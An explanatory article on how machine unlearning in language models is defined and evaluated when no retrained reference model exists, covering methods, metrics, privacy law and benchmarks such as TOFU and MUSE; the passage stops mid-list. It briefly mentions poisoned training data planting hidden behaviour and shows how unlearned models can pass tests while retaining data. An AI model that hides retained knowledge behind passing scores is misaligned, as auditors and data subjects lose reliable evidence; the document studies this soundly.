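# Evaluating unlearning in language models without a retrained reference model

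## What unlearning is, and why the retrained model is usually missing

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the effect of chosen training data. The data might be one person's medical records, a novel, or instructions for making a weapon. The standard for success is a second model trained from scratch without that data. Almost nobody trains this second model for large language models, so developers and auditors judge unlearning by other tests.

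A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that actually came next in the training text get higher probabilities. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. Pretraining is the first stage and uses most of the data. For a model with 32 billion weights, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text, followed by much smaller amounts of mathematics, code and long documents. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a small, selected collection, such as sample conversations or a hospital's own records.

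The three main motives for requests to remove data are privacy, copyright and safety. On privacy, the campaign group Privacy International uses "regurgitation" in *Large language models and data protection* to mean the output of personal data that a developer scraped from the web or that users typed in. The group adds that AI companies struggle to comply with existing data rights. On copyright, *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points to the lawsuits *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. On safety, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists biological agents, routes for chemical synthesis, computer attack techniques and weapons design as knowledge that people may want removed from a model.

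### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set $F$ is the part of the full training set $D$ that the model should forget, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is the rest. When the target is hazardous knowledge, "forget set" often refers loosely to the knowledge itself.

| Model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining only, before the fine-tuning that introduced the forget set |
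| Original model | Training on all of $D$, forget set included |
| Unlearned model | An unlearning method, starting from the original model |
| Retrained model | Training from the start on $R$ only |

Terminology varies between papers. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses "retain model" for what others call the retrained model, and *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "original" for the base model.

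Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data end in two different models, so a training set determines a probability distribution over models and not a single one. Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the disputed word "unlearning" for this case, give the definition in those terms. Let $\Theta'$ be the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ a model trained on $R$. Unlearning is exact if, for every $D$ and every $F \subseteq D$,

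$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ denotes the distribution over models. In plain words, someone who received a model from one of the two routes could do no better than guess which route it came from.

Methods for large models rarely reach that standard, and most work settles for a tolerance. Fix a measure of distance between distributions and a number $\tau \geq 0$. Unlearning is approximate, with tolerance $\tau$, if

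$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau,$$

that is, if the two routes give models that differ by no more than a stated amount. The distance can compare weights, or it can compare behaviour on some collection of prompts.

A common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

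$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. In words: whatever property one checks for, the two routes produce it almost equally often. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and let $S$ be the models that print a certain home address when asked. If 2% of retrained models do so, by lucky guessing, then at most about 3.2% of unlearned models may.

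These definitions describe a procedure, and any single unlearned model is one sample from the distribution of models it can produce. The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge accounted for this in its guidelines, which included training and forgetting on more than 500 copies of a model. Maini and colleagues rule this out for language models because of the expense. Even a laboratory that had one retrained language model would have only one sample from the distribution of retrained models.

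### Why nobody has the retrained model

The usual explanation for the missing retrained model is cost. Shankar and colleagues call retraining "computationally infeasible", but the cost varies widely between models. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-weight Olmo model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, including 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages. At $2 per chip-hour, the 56 days come to $2.75 million. The main run for the 70-billion-weight model in *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss open-model project, used around 6 million GPU-hours. For xAI's Grok 4, a frontier commercial model, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours and $490 million, nearly 180 times the cost of the Olmo model. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

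Calling retraining "infeasible" is therefore an overstatement for a mid-sized model. A company could repeat a $2.75 million run once, but not for every person who asks for deletion. At Grok 4's price, even a single repeat is hard to imagine.

SISA training, described in *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), reduces the amount of retraining needed to delete an item. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and later retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the deleted item. But the developer has to choose this design before training begins and store all the pieces, and Lizzo and Heck consider it rarely practical for modern language models.

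Even with unlimited money, an outsider would lack the data to retrain the model, because developers treat their training sets as proprietary. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, cite this and the scale of the data as the reasons an auditor cannot use the retrained model as a reference. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states that only empirical checks are possible without access to the true corpus. Fully open projects are the exception. The Olmo team published its training data, so an outsider with a few million dollars could in principle filter that data and train the model again.

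But filtering requires a list of what to remove, and often no such list exists. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that developers cannot thoroughly screen billions of documents before training. Maini and colleagues treat finding the forget set as a major challenge separate from unlearning. Finding it is hardest when the target is knowledge. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) says the data of interest "may not always be traceable", because the forget set provided is only a partial proxy for the capability to be removed, and similar information may appear elsewhere in the training data.

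If nobody can say which documents make up $F$, then "a model trained on $D \setminus F$" has no definite meaning, and no budget can produce one. If $F$ is a definite list that misses half the relevant documents, the model can be trained in principle, but it may still learn the dangerous material fully from the half that remains.

The last reason, as Miao and colleagues observe, is that anyone who had the retrained model would not need an unlearning method, because the retrained model already meets every requirement and could be deployed. A test that requires the retrained model is therefore useful mainly in research, where people retrain small models to find out which methods work and then hope the results carry over to large ones.

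### Data from fine-tuning and data from pretraining

All of this applies fully to data that entered in pretraining. When the forget set entered in fine-tuning, retraining starts from the base model and takes little compute. The *TOFU* benchmark relies on this. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 200 fictional authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and fine-tuned small models on them. To make the retrained model, they fine-tuned the base model on 90%, 95% or 99% of the same pairs. Two workstation-class GPUs were enough for all their experiments. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) reports a turnaround of 15 minutes for an experiment with a model of one billion weights. Benchmarks that involve making an off-the-shelf model forget a famous person or hazardous biology have no such reference.

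Miao and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning setting, where retraining takes little compute, is the realistic one, because pretraining data is mostly public and rarely triggers deletion requests, while private data typically enters in fine-tuning. Their argument fits a hospital that adapts an open model to its patient records, but not the copyright suits or hazardous knowledge. It also doesn't fit the case that Maini and colleagues use as their motivation, in which a private individual appears in one Wikipedia article that the developer scraped along with the rest of the web.

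The defence is also awkward because a hospital that can retrain in an afternoon has little use for an unlearning method. But a test that doesn't need the retrained model is valuable to the patient, who has neither the training data nor the weights and must otherwise take the hospital's word that her data was removed from the model.

### The main families of methods

Most unlearning methods are short extra rounds of training with an unusual objective. Dorna and colleagues collect the formulas for those that recur in the literature:

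- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that each step raises the loss there.
- GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set, and so minimises $-L(F) + L(R)$, where $L$ is the average loss.
- NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the forget-set answers as examples of what not to write, and pushes less hard once their probability has dropped well below its level in the original model.
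- SimNPO is a variant of NPO that replaces the comparison with the original model by a fixed margin and adjusts for the length of the answer.
- RMU steers the model's internal activations on forget-set text toward a random vector, and holds the activations on retain-set text where they were.
- "I don't know" training teaches the model to give that reply, or one like it, to questions about the forget set.

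None of these objectives contains the retrained model. The problem is clearest in gradient ascent, which doesn't specify the loss that a model trained without $F$ would have, so training can overshoot that level. Researchers call this over-unlearning. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after as few as two epochs (passes through the forget set). When asked about an invented author's plans, one model replied with a phrase ending in "running running running".

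### Four measures

Token probability is the simplest score. The tester gives the model a question and records the probability it assigns to each token of the correct answer. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so Maini and colleagues take its $n$-th root for an answer of $n$ tokens. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.216 and a score of 0.6.

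ROUGE-L compares the text a model generates with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps, and the recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. An example from Miao and colleagues shows how this can mislead. The reference is "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling", which has ten words. A model that answers "J.K. Rowling is their author" is right but scores 0.2, because only two words match in order. A model that copies the reference but ends with a wrong name scores 0.8, so if low overlap counts as forgetting, the model with the right answer is rated as having forgotten more.

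AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the chance that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second. Suppose a model assigns confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three forget-set texts, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three texts it never saw. The forget-set text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Dorna and colleagues explain that a model that never saw the forget set should have an AUC of 0.5, provided the two groups of texts are otherwise alike.

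The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two whole sets of scores, for instance one score per question from the unlearned model and one from the retrained model. The KS statistic is the largest difference, over all values $x$, between the shares of scores in each set that are at or below $x$. If one model scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 and the other 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, then at $x = 0.20$ the shares are one half and zero. The difference is no larger at any other value, so the statistic is 0.5. Maini and colleagues prefer the KS test to tests that compare only averages or medians, because two models can have the same average and still score quite differently on individual questions.

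The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. For the eight scores above it is 0.77, so the gap is no evidence of a difference. Maini and colleagues use the p-value to measure forgetting and count high values as success. When they compared two different models trained on the same retain set, testing both on that set, the p-value was 0.90. When they compared a model trained on everything with one trained on the retain set, using the forget-set questions, it was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

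A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and the test can detect smaller differences when it uses more questions. With 40 questions, the size of *TOFU*'s smallest forget set, the gap must reach about 0.3 for p to fall to the usual threshold of 0.05. With 400 questions, a gap of about 0.1 is enough.

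## What it can mean to say that a model has forgotten

A developer who announces that a model has forgotten something may be making any of four claims:

1. Removal: the forget set no longer influences the model, which behaves as though it had trained on the retain set alone.
2. Non-disclosure: the model doesn't give out the content of the forget set in its answers.
3. Reduced capability: the model has become worse at some task, such as planning a computer attack.
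4. Irrecoverability: nobody can bring the knowledge back, by unusual prompts or by changing the weights, more easily than they could teach it to a model that never had it.

The definition of irrecoverability includes a comparison because nobody can make a model permanently ignorant of something. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a user can paste the deleted content into a prompt, and the model may then answer as if no unlearning had happened.

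Researchers often put such claims on a single scale. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. Shankar and colleagues use three levels: suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting. They define suppression as holding against someone who can only send ordinary prompts, and true forgetting as holding against every attacker, including one who has the weights. Removal does not guarantee non-disclosure, although a scale with removal as the strongest claim would imply that it does. A model can be free of the forget set's influence and still output the set's content.

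### Where the claims come apart

A model trained to reply "I don't know" to every question about the forget set discloses nothing and fails any test of what it can answer, but its weights may still hold everything they held before. It also behaves unlike the retrained model, which never learned to refuse those questions and will often guess. Yoon and colleagues note that such guesses can be partly right, so the retrained model may score above zero on ROUGE where the refusing model scores zero. If a model refuses every question about one person, that suggests someone trained it to do so.

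The reverse happens when a fact also appears in the retain set. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. They prompted the models with the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the 50-token passages whose second half the models reproduced word for word. Then they deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

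Some of those passages had near-duplicates in the remaining data, and others shared shorter stretches of text with it. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that overlapped only partly with the passages, the share fell to about 1%. So the 40% partly reflects how poorly exact matching identifies a forget set. But the model could complete some passages without a copy in the remaining data, because they followed a pattern such as counting.

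Personal data can be guessable in the same way. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one woman's records but with those of many similar people. When someone enters her address and demographic details, the model correctly infers her health status, so it reveals her private information even though her records were completely removed.

A model can stop disclosing the examples in its forget set but keep a reasoning skill it learned from them. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The company later demands that the developer unlearn the solutions. Afterwards, the model refuses to solve the problems in that collection but still solves new ones better than it would have without training on them. Yoon and colleagues call this skill a derived capability, meaning one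 that plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. Poisoned training data, which plants a hidden behaviour in a model, is another source of such capabilities.

The removal standard requires removing the skill only to the extent that a model retrained without the solutions would lack it. Suppose the model solves 75% of new problems. If the retrained model would solve 60%, there are 15 points of skill left to remove, and if it would solve 75%, there are none. The model scores 75% in both cases, so a test on new problems needs a reference as much as a test on the old ones does.

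Deleting data can also leave a dangerous capability intact. Bogen and colleagues observe that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. A developer could delete every document about chemical weapons, retrain from scratch, and still have a model that can work out some of these formulas.

### The argument for reserving the word

Yoon and colleagues conclude that "machine unlearning" should mean exact or approximate equivalence to retraining, and nothing else. Their argument has five premises:

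1. A request to delete data concerns particular training examples, so it has a definite object, the forget set $F$.
2. Once $F$ and the training procedure are fixed, so is the standard of success: the distribution of models trained on $D \setminus F$.
3. The other goals that go by the same name have no such standard, because someone must choose where the boundary lies.
4. When one word covers both kinds of goal, readers can't tell which guarantee a paper offers, and researchers reuse tests outside the purpose they were built for.
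5. The usual test, whether the model fails to produce a reference answer, doesn't show that the influence of $F$ is gone.

They support the third premise with examples. If a model must forget how to make bombs, should it also forget the relevant chemistry? If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? For the fourth, they cite studies that used the fictional authors in the *TOFU* benchmark without the retrained model and counted failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting. Such a test favors methods that block answers.

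The weakest premise is that there is a definite object to forget. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) start from a more realistic request, in which someone wants a model to stop reproducing a song or a book but doesn't know which documents, quotations or near-copies in the training data are responsible. They found that unlearning a forget set chosen by shared words or exact matches often suppressed the work only weakly. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem for photographs. If a woman asks a developer to delete her pictures, it is unclear whether the request covers family photos or shots where she is in the background.

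Deciding what belongs in the forget set is as much a matter of policy as drawing the boundary around bomb-making. Yoon and colleagues grant that a precise forget set can be hard to specify but don't consider this the core issue. They are right that once the list exists, two auditors who disagree about everything else still test against the same standard. They are less convincing when they contrast an objective problem with a subjective one, since the choice of list can determine whether the model can still reproduce the song.

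What to call things is in any case a convention. For testing, the fifth premise matters most, and it holds whatever word people use.

### Objections and replies

Many people who ask for unlearning care only about exposure. A patient is harmed when someone reads her diagnosis, and she may not care what the weights contain. Bogen and colleagues think that in many cases the parties really want outputs to be suppressed. They cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results within the EU but did not necessarily require it to delete the stored data. Ren and colleagues likewise accept that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

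Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often enough, but argue that it isn't when the request is about influence, as with the mathematical solutions, or when forgetting has to survive later changes to the model. They add that passing on a fixed list of prompts shows control only over the answers to those prompts. Their reply is strongest for models with public weights, since the developer can't make everyone who downloads the model run a filter. The objection is fair for a hosted service with a good filter, at least while the weights stay private.

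Another objection is that retraining costs so much that almost nobody can check whether a model meets the standard, so the standard gives developers little guidance. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be well defined even when it is out of reach, and that substituting an easier goal hides which guarantee is being offered. Where retraining is impossible, they want researchers either to name the best available proxy and say what it fails to capture, or to claim only non-disclosure.

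A theorem makes the complaint sharper. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider two models that learned the same datasets in a different order and then go through identical unlearning by gradient ascent. For linear regression, the difference $\Delta_t$ between their weights after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X,$$

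where $X$ holds the $k$ forget-set inputs and $\eta$ is the step size. The target values cancel when one model's update is subtracted from the other's, and what remains grows at every step in the directions that the forget set covers. If $M$ stretches a difference by 10% per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Two models that drift apart like this can't both stay close to one retrained model.

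Yu and colleagues found the same drift in language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in sequence, varying only the position of the dataset to be forgotten, and then applied the same unlearning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the targeted replies by 14.9 when their dataset had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. Yu and colleagues limit the result to methods that use only the forget set, without retain-set data. The result also concerns what a method can guarantee, so an auditor can still ask whether a particular model resembles the reference, but success on that model is little evidence that the method will work on another.

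Some critics doubt that the retrained model is worth imitating. It may make up a diagnosis for a patient who isn't in its training data, or repeat a deleted fact that also appears in the remaining data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still generate Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs of the character. Yoon and colleagues reply that removing data was never meant to guarantee that a model would be accurate or silent. They argue that a correctly unlearned model should be able to state a fact that appears in data the developer may use, and that anyone who still wants the model to withhold it is asking for a policy on its outputs. This reply addresses complaints about using data without consent, but not complaints about exposing information, which would need a separate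 test of non-disclosure.

The mildest proposal is to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, much as Ren and colleagues do with "removal-intended" and "suppression-intended". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided that each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and baseline. That condition matters because the two groups classify the same methods differently. Ren and colleagues list gradient ascent and NPO as removal-intended, while Yoon and colleagues classify both as suppression. A method's intended effect is also not evidence of its actual effect, and Ren and colleagues themselves discuss evidence that many removal methods work like suppression in practice.

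### What European privacy law asks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Bogen and colleagues stress that lawyers still dispute how this right applies to trained models. There is firmer guidance on the related question of when a developer may say that a model holds no personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out a test for anonymity in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the likelihood that someone extracts their data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer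 or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

Of the four claims, this standard covers non-disclosure and much of irrecoverability. The EDPB requires regulators to consider direct access to the model, so filtering its answers isn't enough, and it expects a public model to face a wider range of attacks than one that only employees can access. Because the standard applies to every person, a low average leak rate isn't enough if the model reliably reveals one patient's record. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Developers must also keep adequate records of how they process personal data. Ideally, regulators should check these records for certain items, possibly including reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If a regulator can't confirm, even with these records, that the developer took effective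 measures to make the model anonymous, it may find a breach of the duty of accountability.

The board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) come closer to the retrained model. Under the draft, an inference counts against anonymity only if it relies on the person's own records. Guessable answers therefore don't count. For example, one may infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but this doesn't turn the general statement into data about Connor. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

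To find out whether it does, the EDPB would ideally trace how the inference arises. If the process is too opaque, it suggests comparing two versions of the product, one made with the person's records and one without. If only the first version can make the inference, the inference relies on her data. For a language model, the second version is the retrained model. When that comparison is impossible too, a developer may try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population. The draft expressly does not address what the law requires when it mandates erasure, so passing this test wouldn't by itself satisfy a deletion request.

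### When a score counts as evidence

The same comparison gives a rule for every test of removal: a score supports forgetting only as far as it is likelier from a model that never saw the data than from one that still holds it. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that the unlearned model behaves like one that never saw the data, $H$ the hypothesis that it still holds the data, and $s$ the score. Leaving partial forgetting aside, Bayes' rule gives

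$$\frac{\Pr(N \mid s)}{\Pr(H \mid s)} = \frac{\Pr(s \mid N)}{\Pr(s \mid H)} \times \frac{\Pr(N)}{\Pr(H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The score is evidence for forgetting if this ratio is above 1, evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and not evidence either way if the ratio is 1.

Suppose an auditor asks 20 questions about a patient's record, each with four options. A model that was never trained on the record would guess at random, and the first column of percentages below is calculated from that. The second column is invented. It assumes that, among models that still hold the record, half answer from it, 30% avoid the right option because unlearning penalised it, and 20% score near chance.

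| Correct answers | Never saw the record | Still holds it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 2.4% | 30% | 0.08 |
| 2–8 | 93.5% | 20% | 4.7 |
| 9–20 | 4.1% | 50% | 0.08 |

If the auditor began with even odds, a result between 2 and 8 raises the probability that the model has forgotten to 82%. If she began at 20%, because most methods she has seen only suppress knowledge, it rises to 54%. A result of zero is strong evidence against forgetting, although a benchmark that rewards low accuracy would give it the highest score.

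The second column has to include suppressed models. The original model nearly always scores above 8, so an auditor who fills in the column from that model alone will get a very large ratio for any model whose answers have got worse, whatever the reason.

The first column is just as easy to get wrong. Suppose the questions contain clues, such as a list of medicines that points to the diagnosis, and a model that never saw the record can answer half the questions correctly. Only 25% of such models would score between 2 and 8, so the ratio for that result would drop from 4.7 to about 1.3, even though the unlearned model hasn't changed. A retrained model would have scored about 10, which would have revealed the clues. Without one, the auditor must get the first probability from another source, such as the base model, small models with known training data, or questions about comparable patients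 whose records were never in the data.

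## Question benchmarks: invented people, real entities and hazardous knowledge

Most published claims of unlearning are based on sets of questions. A tester asks the unlearned model about material it should forget (the forget set) and material it should keep, hoping for poor answers only on the forget set. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found this design in 82% of them. Two question sets, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31%.

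The suites differ most in where they get the baseline, the score of a model that never saw the material. In TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), the model learns the forget set through fine-tuning, so retraining one without it takes little compute. The same is true of *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which uses news articles and novels. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses real people whom models already learned about in pretraining, and it provides no baseline. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, and most researchers who use it take 25%, the average score of random guessing, as the baseline.

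| Suite | What the model should forget | Questions about it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | 40, 200 or 400 | Retrained model |
| MUSE | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter books | Passages to continue, and questions about the text | Retrained model, though only the privacy score depends on it |
| RWKU | 200 famous people | 13,131 | None |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security | 3,668 (4,157 in the first version) | 25%, by assumption |

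### TOFU and the truth ratio

Maini and colleagues used fictional authors so that nothing about them could be in the pretraining data. Their trial set of 50 authors was too predictable, because GPT-4 put most birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled the book titles with words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". For the final set, they specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in the prompt, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

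Even so, a model that knows nothing about these authors doesn't score zero. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on samples from the set and the smaller Phi-1.5 had 0.44, probably because the answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.98 and 0.87.

Maini and colleagues therefore needed a measure that depends less on wording. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers in the same form. The truth ratio is

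$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. In words, it is the average score of the wrong answers divided by the score of the right one, with each score adjusted for length. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning can inflate the probability of the exact sentence in the training data.

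One of the questions is which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in. The paraphrased answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong answer puts "Romance" in the same sentence. With invented scores, three models might compare like this:

| Model | Right answer | Average wrong answer | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
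| Retrained | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Over-unlearned | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

The target is 0.90. A ratio of 3 means the model favors false answers over the true one, which it could hardly do without retaining some information about the true one.

Forget quality compares these ratios between the unlearned and retrained models across the whole forget set. Suppose the forget set has 40 questions, and 30 of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.5, compared with 14 of the retrained model's. If this is the widest gap between the two distributions, the KS statistic is 0.40 and the p-value, which is the forget quality, is about 0.003. If the widest gap were 0.20, the p-value would be about 0.40. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the paper that introduced NPO, treats a forget quality above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

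A second score, model utility, measures how much the model has retained. It combines token probability, ROUGE and the truth ratio on three other sets of questions: the remaining invented authors, real authors (100 questions) and world facts (117 questions, according to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025)). Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine resulting scores so that one very low score greatly reduces model utility. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

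The first results, in January 2024, were poor. Maini and colleagues tried four methods on two models. With the smallest forget set, none reached a forget quality of 0.05, even after ten epochs. With the larger sets, some runs reached it, but those models had become unusable.

Scores then rose quickly. Later that year, *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) described forgetting 1% of the authors as fairly straightforward, with every method it compared close to the retrained model after one epoch. This may have seemed easy partly because the test can detect only large gaps with 40 questions. With 10% of the authors, some runs reached the best possible forget quality and then lost it as training continued, which is how over-unlearning should appear on this measure. Researchers still use TOFU with its retrained model. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM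 Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (October 2026) sends deletion requests one after another and computes forget quality over all of them together, so a method loses points if information deleted earlier resurfaces.

### High scores, distant models

Matching truth ratios is a much weaker condition than matching behaviour. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, tested the difference with a measure called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). They let both models write answers freely and compute how probable each model finds the other's answers. With $p_U$ for the unlearned model and $p_R$ for the retrained one,

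$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_R}\left[\log \frac{p_R(x \mid q)}{p_U(x \mid q)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_U}\left[\log \frac{p_U(x \mid q)}{p_R(x \mid q)}\right].$$

The value is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it has no upper limit. Cho and colleagues estimated it from 100 sampled answers per question. They also compared retrained models that differed only in their random seed, to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

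They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and applied five unlearning methods. All five left the model much further from a retrained model than two retrained models are from each other. With DPO (direct preference optimization, used here to make the model prefer refusals) and NPO, the distance often levelled off while still large. With gradient ascent and GradDiff, it grew as unlearning went on. IHL (inverted hinge loss) had nearly perfect forget quality and good utility after unlearning 10% of TOFU's invented authors, but the resulting model was still far from the retrained one.

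One question asks for the profession of an author's father. Three retrained models, none of which had been trained on the answer, gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. The DPO model gave that guess a probability of about one in 900 million. The gradient-ascent model's most likely output was the word "narratives" repeated, and the IHL model's was "the the the the".

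A model that writes "the the the the" can get a good TOFU score, perhaps because the truth ratio depends only on the relative scores of right and wrong answers. If unlearning divides both scores by 100, the ratio stays the same. Maini and colleagues chose a ratio because two models retrained with different seeds can give the same answer different absolute probabilities, but this choice means the measure can miss a general collapse.

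Forget quality can also miss text that the model retains. After gradient ascent on 1% of the authors, one of Cho and colleagues' models improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic version of forget quality, where 0 is perfect, yet it still recited forget-set answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score fell to −31.05. The example shows that forget quality can improve greatly with almost no forgetting. It doesn't show that a reciting model can pass, because this one would still have failed the 0.05 threshold.

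Cho and colleagues ran the same test on image generators and found the clearest case of a model scoring well while moving further from the retrained model. After unlearning with EDiff, a generator produced no recognisable Van Gogh picture in 98% of attempts. But its FADE against a retrained generator rose from 108 before unlearning to 328 after it, while two retrained generators differed by only 1.9.

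A large FADE value is strong evidence against removal in the strict sense, because the model doesn't behave as though it had never seen the data. But it isn't evidence that the model still holds the data, since gibberish and polite refusals also produce large values. FADE also requires the retrained model, so auditors can rarely use it.

### TOFU without its retrained model

Yoon and colleagues criticise papers that use TOFU without its retrained model, including two from 2025 by Yuan and colleagues and by Wuerkaixi and colleagues. These papers implicitly use zero as the baseline, but the retrained model scores above zero. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about repeated sampling, also reports how often a model's single most probable answer implies the correct one. For a model with one billion parameters, the rate was 34.3% before unlearning, 19.0% after NPO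 and 9.5% after a variant called BLUR-NPO. The retrained model scored 8.3%, so BLUR-NPO was only about one point above the retrained model, though 9.5 points above zero.

A zero baseline also lets trivial solutions score well. Thaker and colleagues left the fine-tuned model unchanged and added a filter that replaced the answer with a refusal whenever the question or answer contained the full name of a forget-set author. The filter blocked every question about the 1% and 5% forget sets and 99.7% of those about the 10% set, and it let through everything it should. Judged by failure to answer, this is almost perfect unlearning, although the model has forgotten nothing. The filter gets no such credit when the comparison is with a retrained model. It gives every answer containing the name a probability of zero, so the truth ratio is undefined.

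### MUSE and RWKU

TOFU consists of short questions and answers, and many deletion requests concern longer texts. Lee and colleagues built one collection from BBC articles published after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to keep. In the other, the model should forget the Harry Potter novels and keep a fan encyclopedia about them. They set six criteria:

1. No verbatim memorization: given the opening of a passage from the forget set, the model shouldn't continue it as the original does. The score is the ROUGE-L overlap.
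2. No knowledge memorization: the model shouldn't be able to answer questions that GPT-4 wrote from the forget set, again by ROUGE-L.
3. No privacy leakage: membership inference shouldn't reveal that the forget set was in the training data.
4. Utility: the model should still answer questions about the retain set.
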